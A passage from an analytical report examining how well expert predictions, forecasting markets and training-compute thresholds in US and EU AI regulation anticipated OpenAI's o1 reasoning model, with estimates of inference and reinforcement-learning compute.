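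To translate thinking time into model size, he used Jones's experiments with Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute made up for one order of magnitude of training compute. Four extra orders of magnitude of thinking would then be worth

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

orders of magnitude of training. He rounded this to three and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He offered the figure only as what would follow if language behaved like Hex, and nobody had shown that it did.

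His account of the training was very close to what OpenAI announced. He wrote that "perhaps a small amount of RL" would teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions. In a footnote, he explained that ordinary pretraining had not already done this because the internet contains very little text in which someone records their complete reasoning over a month of work. Ord's estimate of about 1% in extra training cost supports his prediction that the amount of RL could be small.

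The rest of the forecast was much less useful as a warning. Aschenbrenner named no developer and gave no date beyond his general expectation of AGI by 2027. He listed longer thinking as one of three main ingredients for turning a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. He called another ingredient, using a computer, perhaps the most straightforward, but OpenAI released o1 several months before its browsing agent. He also expected the important methods to stay secret and open-source developers to have a much harder time, but DeepSeek published its method for R1-Zero four months after o1-preview.

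Except for Brown's February interview, the predictions closest to the method came from people who worked or had worked at OpenAI. Brown's posts, Karpathy's slides and Aschenbrenner's essay may partly reflect what the three men had seen inside the company, and if so, these predictions are less independent of the leaks than they look. People still quote them, but over the same period other researchers made equally confident claims about longer context windows, better data and AI agents, and a reader in 2024 had no obvious way to tell which of these advances would come first.

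### Rebuilding Q* from published papers

The leak of November 2023 gave commentators a name, a hint about maths and not much more. Nathan Lambert (2023), in *The Q\*, hypothesis*, offered a reconstruction two days later in his newsletter Interconnects. He read the name as a combination of Q-values, which in reinforcement learning estimate the future reward from an action, and A*, a standard algorithm for finding a path through a network. That left the question of what a language model would search over, and his answer was steps of reasoning. He suggested that OpenAI might:

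1. have the model generate many branching solutions, as in Tree of Thoughts;
2. use a process reward model to score every step, with AI supplying the labels that humans had supplied before;
3. fine-tune the model on the scored steps by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed stock of examples.

Lambert was right, most importantly, that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train a model on its own reasoning. He also noticed that researchers had mostly used step-level verifiers to choose among finished answers, and he expected a larger gain from training against them. The details of his account look doubtful now, since DeepSeek dropped both process reward models and tree search and trained on newly generated attempts instead of a fixed set.

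Lambert took the "vast computing resources" mentioned by Reuters to mean the cost of labelling training data. He did not suggest that the finished model would use far more compute on every question, which was the other half of the method. This may be why he called the advance a much smaller leap than people believed.

Lee's reconstruction in Understanding AI followed within weeks and was broader. He started from OpenAI's papers on verifiers and noticed that their approach resembled AlphaGo, in which one network proposes moves and another judges the resulting position. A language model could propose steps, a verifier could judge them, and a tree search could connect the two. He guessed that Q* was an attempt to build such a system and, ideally, to train it by reinforcement learning. Brown's arrival at OpenAI was one of his main clues. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also linked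 Q* to Brown in a November post, saying that it was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Brown to work on it.

Lee asked GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables, given a list of people who refused to sit together. It filled three tables sensibly and then got stuck because the remaining guests could not share a table. To solve the puzzle, it needed to undo an earlier choice. Lee considered letting GPT-4 do this by writing more text, but thought that "wouldn't scale well". He preferred to give it a kind of backspace key and a record of the combinations it had tried.

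Writing more text worked, because o1 backtracked within a single chain of thought. Lee had described this mechanism nine months earlier but reasonably rejected it, since GPT-4 could not use a long chain reliably. He did not consider that reinforcement learning might teach a model to do so.

He also named two obstacles. One, which he was right to consider important, was that training at scale needs an automatic way to check answers. As recently as May 2023, OpenAI had been paying people to check reasoning steps.

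Lee thought the other obstacle was more fundamental. A person who fails at a problem learns from the failure and does better on the next attempt, while a language model's parameters stay fixed after training. He suspected that a truly general reasoning engine would need a new architecture that let a model learn as it worked, which he thought "might be a while" off.

Lee's view was too pessimistic as a forecast of o1. DeepSeek later showed that reinforcement learning could produce long, self-correcting reasoning in an existing base model. A long chain of thought also gives a model a limited form of what Lee wanted, because its failed attempts stay in the context and can influence the next one. Lee had pointed out that Tree of Thoughts discards this information whenever it changes branch. But his claim was about a fully general reasoner, and o1 was not one, since its gains were uneven. Its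 release showed that useful progress did not have to wait for a new architecture, but this did not refute his claim.

On 23 November 2023, the day after the Q* leak, Gary Marcus wrote that he was sceptical because breakthroughs rarely turn out to be as general as people first hope. He compared Q* to driverless cars, where each advance had helped a bit without making the cars reliable everywhere. He also compared it to the robot hand with which OpenAI had solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, which got a lot of press a year or two before the company closed its robotics division. He ridiculed the idea that solving grade-school maths pointed to a threat to humanity, and did not try to reconstruct the method behind Q*.

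Marcus hedged more than his joke about Bing suggested. He admitted in the same article that a failure by a 2023 product could reveal nothing about what Q* might do in 2024 or 2025, and called the matter "still an empirical question". His general rule was partly right about the breadth of o1's gains, which were uneven, but it gave no reason to expect even a narrow improvement as large as the one that followed. The project went from reports of grade-school maths to 74.4% on the AIME in under ten months.

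Scored against the four parts of the event, the predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Lead time | Method | Developer | Date | Size and breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown to Imbue | 581 days | More compute per answer | None | None | "Huge" gains from a general method |
| Brown's posts | About 15 months | The same, by generalising methods from games | OpenAI | None | Large benefits, at up to 1,000 times the cost |
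| Legg | 322 days | Search; step-by-step reasoning | None | None | Creative problem-solving |
| Karpathy | 294 days | Time for accuracy; reinforcement learning where a reward exists | None | "A few years", too late | Correctly limited to fields with a reward |
| Marcus | 294 days | None | OpenAI | None | Narrow, and too small for maths |
| Lambert | 293 days | Reinforcement learning on reasoning; probably wrong about search | OpenAI | None | Too small |
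| Lee | About 9 months | The same, plus a verifier | OpenAI | "A while" for a general reasoner | A possible step towards general reasoning |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 days | Both halves | None | By 2027, too late | Up to a GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jump |

Marcus, Lambert and Lee named OpenAI only because the press had, so the table gives them more credit than they earned in that column.

The agreement on tree search is also weaker evidence than it appears. Lambert and Lee both read OpenAI's 2023 paper on step-level verifiers, the Tree of Thoughts paper and the same few news articles, and both knew the history of AlphaGo. People who start from the same documents often make the same mistake. A reader who counted the experts in favour of search in December 2023 would have become more confident in a method that DeepSeek later managed without.

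### Questions about Q*

Forecasting sites, unlike most essays, give probabilities that anyone can score afterwards, but their questions on Q\* did not measure whether forecasters expected a shift to reasoning models. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024) opened on 1 January and drew 618 forecasters. Their combined estimate ended at 2%, and the question resolved No.

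The forecasters had not been that confident all year. Metaculus also published a baseline score of 63.3 for the group. Under the site's usual rule, a forecast that gives probability p to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question scores

S = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

with the result averaged over the life of the question. A score of 63.3 corresponds to p = 2^(−0.367), or about 0.78. The group therefore did about as well as someone who had given Yes a steady 22%, which means that many forecasters must at some point have thought publication was a real possibility.

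Neither figure is a good guide to whether forecasters expected o1, because they were predicting whether OpenAI would explain a leaked code name, Q*. They correctly predicted that it would not. The question resolved No despite OpenAI's research post that September, presumably because the company did not present the post as a description of Q*.

The same thing happened on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Its market *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q\* Algorithm in 2024* also resolved No, even though OpenAI had put o1 in ChatGPT that September. Yet traders in another Manifold market, *Does OpenAI's Q\* 'breakthrough' represent a significant advance in AI capabilities?*, treated o1 as Q\*. The price there stood at 96% shortly after o1's release, and one trader checked that o1 would count as Q\*. That price has no value as a warning because it came after the release.

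Traders in Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?* disagreed about the evidence. One wanted the market resolved as No immediately, arguing that Altman had encouraged a false rumour. Another bought Yes after reading the Quiet-STaR paper of March 2024, which described a reasoning method with a similar name. Someone replied, correctly, that its authors had no connection with OpenAI. But the buyer was right to consider this line of research, since a Reuters source compared the project to the original STaR that July.

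None of these four questions was about inference compute. They concerned a name, an announcement or a general judgement of importance, so a forecaster who believed Brown or Karpathy could not express that belief by answering them. A question such as "Will a major developer release a model that typically uses ten times more compute on a hard question than on an easy one by the end of 2024?" would have been a more direct test, and would have resolved the same way whatever OpenAI called the product.

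### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid the problem of names and have a longer record. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind, which recruited superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. In their newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper compared the forecasts with the actual scores.

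The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH and believed most of his colleagues were more cautious still. The test's creators had contributed to the pessimism. When they introduced it in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and they wrote that scores were rising so slowly with model size that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

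That miss of 37 points is slightly larger than the gap on MATH between GPT-4o and o1 in OpenAI's comparison. Anyone in August 2024 who remembered the contest knew that a jump of that size had recently happened on the same test, though skilled forecasters had considered it almost impossible. It would have been reasonable to allow for another.

Steinhardt's forecasts improved quickly. In mid-2022 he published probability distributions for July 2023 scores. The true MATH score fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score fell at his 66th. He judged that machine learning researchers also forecast both benchmarks reasonably well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

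Both groups in the tournament forecast training costs badly, predicting that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, and that this spending would produce another leap in capability and surprise the experts again. o1 did bring a surprise, but it did not come from a bigger training budget.

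### A survey taken after o1

Forecasters did much better once reasoning models existed. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked people to predict where several AI measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI later compared 421 forecasters' answers with the results, and Cotra came third. Most of the forecasters worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

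| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2.0%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
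| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks much more accurate than the 2021 forecast for MATH, but much of the rise in scores had already happened by the time some people answered. OpenAI's o3 had raised the record from 2.0% to 24%, more than half of the total rise to 40.7%. AI Digest added the o3 scores to its reference figures several weeks after opening the survey, so some people were shown the old numbers. Those who had seen the o3 scores needed to expect only about 16 more points from a method that was clearly working.

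The forecasters did less well on Cybench, where they underestimated performance by 20 points. Epoch AI found from their written explanations that some had judged the test to be hard but had not extrapolated the existing trend in scores. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The largest proportional error was in the revenue forecasts. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was probably nearer $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8 in the year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the result. The respondents were more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone, yet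 they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The survey had no question about how much of the companies' compute would go into answering customers' questions.

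## Why counts of training compute were badly placed to warn

The AI Digest survey had no questions about the compute used to answer customers, and training compute, the most widely used public measure of AI development, also excluded it. By 2024 Epoch AI had estimated training compute for hundreds of models, and governments had based regulations on it. Someone who followed only this number would have had no warning of o1, because much of the improvement came from compute it does not include.

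### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders reconstruct it. If they know a language model's size and how much text it learned from, they can use two approximations that Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, set out for Epoch AI:

training compute = 6 × N × D

inference compute per token = 2 × N

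N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes three times as much compute per token as generating text because it also requires a backward pass through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* estimates that this backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which implies roughly 300 billion tokens of text. It takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, a trillionth of the training total.

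If the developer keeps the model's size secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so training GPT-3 would have taken about 1,600 of them a week. Real training runs are slower, and researchers have to guess by how much. Heim and Koessler didn't think such details were critical. The compute used in the largest runs had been doubling about every six months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is only about six months off the trend.

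Training compute became an indicator of capability because of scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past experiments. They relate the size of a model and its training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. One version that Villalobos and Atkinson use is

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers find by experiment. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow, so loss falls predictably as a developer spends more on training. Heim and Koessler add two looser links. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the three links is exact.

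The formula has no term for the length of an answer. It describes how well a model predicts existing text, so it can't show that the same model might do much better after writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

### The legal thresholds

In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to notify the government when they were developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

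The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It can also argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that such thresholds are meant to select potentially dangerous models for closer attention, and that they rely on scaling laws.

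At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so both thresholds applied mainly to rich developers. They wrote that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10²⁵, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

Someone who expected the next jump in capability to come from a jump in training compute would have been waiting for the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Progress looked slow by this measure, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o used less than twice GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI released o1 with no sign of a model above that threshold.

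### The compute that the count leaves out

A model's performance on a task depends on at least two amounts of compute:

performance = f(T, I)

Counts of training compute leave out the compute a model uses on each answer. This did little harm as long as developers kept that compute low, because performance then depended mainly on training compute.

Developers had a good reason to keep the compute used per answer low. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined 300 million people each sending a model one 1,000-token query a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model the size of GPT-3 takes about as much compute as producing 10 trillion tokens, so a year of answers would take about ten times as much as the training. A company with that many customers saves far more by making each answer cheaper than by making training cheaper.

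On 28 July 2023, 412 days before o1's release, Villalobos and Atkinson published estimates of how far inference compute could replace training compute without any loss of performance:

| Type of task | Training compute falls by a factor of | Inference compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | About 10 | 10 to 100 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | About 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
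| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

They had seen the last row only in programming and formal proofs, and had low confidence in it. They got those figures by extending a curve to twice the range of their data, and results on an easier set of maths problems levelled off.

The first row shows the problem. Suppose one company trains a large model with 10²⁵ operations and another trains a small one with 10²⁴. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that producing one token takes about the square root of the training compute.

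1. The large model uses √10²⁵, or about 3.2 × 10¹² operations, per token. A direct answer of 100 tokens takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴.
2. To match that answer, the small model needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, which is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ to 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.
3. The small model uses only 10¹² operations per token, so this pays for 3,200 to 32,000 tokens.

The small model has to write thousands of tokens where the large one writes 100, either as one long chain of thought or as many short attempts. OpenAI suggested allowing 25,000 reasoning tokens for a suitable o1 prompt, which falls within this range. But the small model's training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, however long its answers are. Even at 32,000 tokens per answer, the small model would have to answer about 30 million questions before its inference compute equalled its training compute.

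Other estimates of the exchange rate give similar results. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Making up for one order of magnitude of training then takes 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or about 27 times as much. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord also points out that many ways of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times more might waste most of it.

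Villalobos and Atkinson's report was a good warning in some respects. They wrote that GPT-4 could probably simulate a model larger than any in existence, at least on some tasks. Their more cautious estimate of the gain was equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute, about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But they expected these amplified models to be too expensive to offer at scale, whereas OpenAI put o1-preview in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. Their numbers also came mainly from search and repeated sampling. They had no figure for chain of thought, the technique o1 used, because they had found little data on how its benefits grew with compute.

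A second Epoch AI analysis used these exchange rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Here T and I are the totals for training and for all customers' answers. If α orders of magnitude of inference can replace β orders of magnitude of training, the total bill after a shift of size t is

10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I

A developer minimizes its total compute cost when a small shift between training and inference, in either direction, no longer lowers it. Suppose α orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace β orders of magnitude of training compute, and let T and I be the spending on training and inference. Setting the derivative of total cost to zero gives αI = βT, so the share spent on training should be α ÷ (α + β). If 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, that share is 60%. Epoch AI concluded that the two kinds of spending should be roughly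 equal, as long as the trade-off holds near the developer's current split. A developer that follows this rule will spend about 40% of its compute budget on inference, which a count of training compute leaves out, and can move more there whenever less inference is needed to replace the same amount of training.

### What exact figures for o1 would have shown

OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but even the exact figure would have given little warning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor and attributes o1's gains to training on chains of thought rather than to much more training compute. If the two models share a base model, their training compute is almost the same, even though o1 scored 65 points higher on the AIME.

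The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models was too small a part of total training compute to stand out. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Public figures for the reasoning phase of later models are also low. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reporting on another Epoch AI analysis, puts typical reasoning phases at 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 3, one of the largest models at the time, took more than 10²⁶ in total. Nvidia used about 140,000 hours on its H100 chips, or roughly 10²³ operations, for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ for Phi-4-reasoning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* repeats an estimate that the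 reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model.

These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because Nvidia and Microsoft relied heavily on training data generated by other AI models, and because developers disagree about which steps count as reasoning training.

The estimates for OpenAI's own models are indirect. Epoch AI puts the training compute of o3, the successor to o1, at less than three times GPT-4's. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as researchers commonly estimate, o3 took less than 6 × 10²⁵ and stayed below the US threshold. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. If o3's took 10²⁴ operations, at the top of The Decoder's range, o1's took about 10²³, which would add half a percent to the compute of a 2 × 10²⁵ base model. This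 is close to Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Outside estimates of undisclosed training compute are not precise enough to detect a difference of 1%.

Outsiders would also have learned the figure too late. A developer can calculate a planned model's training compute before training starts, which Heim and Koessler list among the measure's main advantages. But the public usually has to wait until release, when researchers can start to estimate the model's size from its speed, price and performance. The US order would have given the government earlier notice, but only of models above 10²⁶.

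The count also covers only the final training run, while researchers discover new methods in experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, drawing on media reports, says that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to training runs and answering customers. Someone who saw those experiments might have noticed OpenAI's growing interest in reinforcement learning. But even a count that included them would not have shown this interest, because an operation used for reinforcement learning counts the same as one used for training on more web pages.

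### Earlier warnings about the measure

Researchers had pointed out weaknesses in the measure before o1. In December 2023, nine months before the release, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* tried to express the value of post-training techniques in units of training compute. Villalobos was one of its four authors, along with Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Guillem Bas. For each technique they used the following procedure:

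1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.

The ratio C′ / C is the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique improves performance by as much as training with five times more compute, its gain is 5. Four of the entries show how much the gains and costs varied:

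| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a verifier choose from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
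| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote | Over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two maths benchmarks | About 10% | Over 16 times for science, over 64 for maths |

The first row closely matches the example of the two companies. On those benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that reasons step by step would perform like one trained with at least 9 × 10²⁴, but would use about ten times the inference compute. Epoch AI summarizes the study as finding a typical gain between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks, with some techniques matching 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. Another technique in the survey was close to the training idea behind STaR and o1. Models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, the solutions were checked automatically, and the models learned from the correct ones. This required a one-time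 use of compute equal to about 0.04% of training compute.

The survey had limits as a forecast. The four researchers ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure, since many were lower bounds taken from papers that had not set out to measure such gains. A technique can also raise a model's maths score as much as 20 times more training compute would without making the model as useful overall, because extra pretraining helps with almost everything. The researchers could not say how much several techniques would add up to, or whether the gains would grow with larger models. They did predict that improvements needing little compute would continue, and they advised developers to keep a "safety buffer" by taking precautions before a model reached a dangerous level. Epoch AI later estimated that the methods behind reasoning models let a model reach the same performance with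 about a tenth of the pretraining, which is well within the typical range the survey had given.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker attacked the thresholds more directly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published on 8 July 2024, 66 days before o1. She argued, rightly as o1 later proved, that "inference-time compute" could greatly change the risk from a model and that the thresholds ignored it completely. Her examples included chain of thought and choosing the best of several samples.

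Her figure for the effect, 5 to 20 times, came from the December 2023 survey. Heim and Koessler quoted the same range and also cited Villalobos and Atkinson. By the summer of 2024, a reader could have found this range in several places and mistaken it for agreement between independent researchers, when most of the apparent agreement came from one small group connected with Epoch AI.

Hooker also objected that the laws didn't say how to count operations in several common cases. Developers often build on models released by others, so nobody may know the total. Some models use only part of their network for each question, and some products combine several models, none of which crosses the threshold alone. She also showed that small models were improving fast. Over about two years, the best daily score on one public leaderboard among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about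 39% to 77% on average. This is good evidence that a model trained with little compute isn't necessarily weak, but it is weaker evidence about the most capable models, since small models can catch up with larger ones without the best model improving.

Her essay would have misled a forecaster in one respect. She thought the next significant gain in efficiency would probably need an entirely different network architecture, but OpenAI and DeepSeek got their gains by training existing kinds of language model in a new way.

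### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler published the fullest defence of the thresholds and revised it on 6 August 2024, 37 days before o1. They accepted most of the criticism but thought Hooker had misjudged the thresholds' purpose. In their view, a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and the precautions a developer must take should then depend on detailed evaluations. Training compute suits this purpose because it is easy to calculate, cloud companies can verify it without seeing a developer's secrets, and it spares small companies. A benchmark score is a better guide to capability, but nobody can measure it before the model exists, and a developer can adjust the score to avoid regulation.

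By this standard the measure did fairly well with o1. If o1 was built on a model of GPT-4's size or larger, it was above the EU threshold, so the European Commission could have demanded an evaluation once the Act's duties applied, which they did not yet do in September 2024. The threshold would have put o1 in the same class as GPT-4o, and the evaluation would have shown the difference between them. But regulators would have learned about the jump by testing the finished model, so the threshold could have worked as a filter without giving any advance warning.

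Inference scaling also needs a strong base model, and training compute is still a reasonable guide to who has one. In the sampling experiments of July 2024, the older Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in one set, even after 10,000 attempts. The survey of December 2023 found that post-training techniques often start to work only when a model is large enough. A list of companies that had trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations would therefore have been a sensible list of candidates to build the first reasoning model, and it would have included OpenAI. This was the most useful information that counts of training compute could have given about o1, but these companies were already well known.

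DeepSeek's R1 shows the limits of such a list. By the company's published figures, its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

operations, a third of the EU threshold. The base model was strong for its training compute, partly because it activates only a small part of its network at a time. DeepSeek built one of the first successful reasoning models from it, and a filter set at 10²⁵ would have missed it.

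Heim and Koessler also expected post-training to improve models step by step, without letting them "leapfrog" models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that regulators could set thresholds about one order of magnitude lower to allow for future techniques. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving equals that margin and is half, in orders of magnitude, of the usual hundredfold step between GPT generations. On average, then, o1 did not leapfrog several generations, and the margin would have been about right, but it would have been too small for the kinds of problem on which extra thinking helps most.

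They were less successful on the speed of the change and on what to count. They expected any weakening of the link between training compute and capability to be gradual. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, but reasoning methods delivered the equivalent in a single release. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining, although a recital of the EU AI Act says the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of training data. Their reasons were that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that counting every version would be impractical.

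The 1% figure soon became a poor guide. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. Growth at that pace can't last much longer than a year, because reasoning training would soon use up the whole training budget.

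### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest case of training compute ranking models in the wrong order came in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* calculates that continuing the hundredfold growth of earlier generations would have required about 10²⁷ operations to pretrain GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

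Epoch AI explains this with a simplified budget. Suppose OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, $202 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations and $22 million buys about 3.1 × 10²⁵. The US threshold would have covered the more expensive model but not the cheaper one that matched it, while the EU threshold would have covered both. The conversion is very rough, since Epoch AI chose its dollar figures for illustration and, according to a footnote, GPT-4.5 may have cost closer to $500 million. But a higher figure would put the more expensive model even further above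 the US threshold.

The record after GPT-4 supports Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and capability changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a more than 50-fold increase over that period. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, exceeded three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat their rivals.

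Epoch AI's analysis also gives some support to Heim and Koessler's position, because it did not conclude that size had stopped mattering. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments, computing and high-quality training data than it had time to assemble. It was under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary and thought that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6, would probably use more than GPT-4.5. On this account, training compute remains a rough guide to capability over several years, but it can fall while capability rises for a year or more after a new method appears, which is when a warning would be most useful.

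Epoch AI also doubts that anyone can say exactly what a training compute total should include. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total may or may not include the compute that went into the large one. The EU recital mentions generating training data, but the total excludes the compute a model uses to reason for customers after its release. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this compute among the things that current thresholds do not capture.

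## Whether redesigned compute measures would have warned

Since OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, lawmakers have widened the legal definition of training compute, and researchers have proposed tracking chips, spending, tokens and the scores that models reach at different budgets. The people who designed these measures already knew about o1, so most of the measures roughly fit it, as expected. A fairer test is to apply each measure to the data that existed in 2023 and 2024, and to ask who held that data, what it would have shown, and how long before o1's release.

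### Counting reinforcement learning in the total

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, ten months after o1. An annex explains how developers should add up the compute that the AI Act compares with its 10²⁵ threshold. As a general rule, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any used directly to update its parameters. A developer that trains on private synthetic data also counts the compute it used to generate that data, including for samples it discarded.

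The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers it. During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek would have to count the compute for all 16 as well as for the updates that followed. Developers may leave out the training of a separate reward model, the testing of the finished model, and exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. The last exclusion covers the experiments in which a new method first appears.

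Only OpenAI could have made this calculation in 2024, and it would have given almost no warning. Reasoning training probably added half a percent to o1's total compute, and the Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30%, which is 60 times as much. Even if reasoning training had kept growing tenfold every four months after o1, it would have taken about seven months, until around April 2025, to exceed the permitted error.

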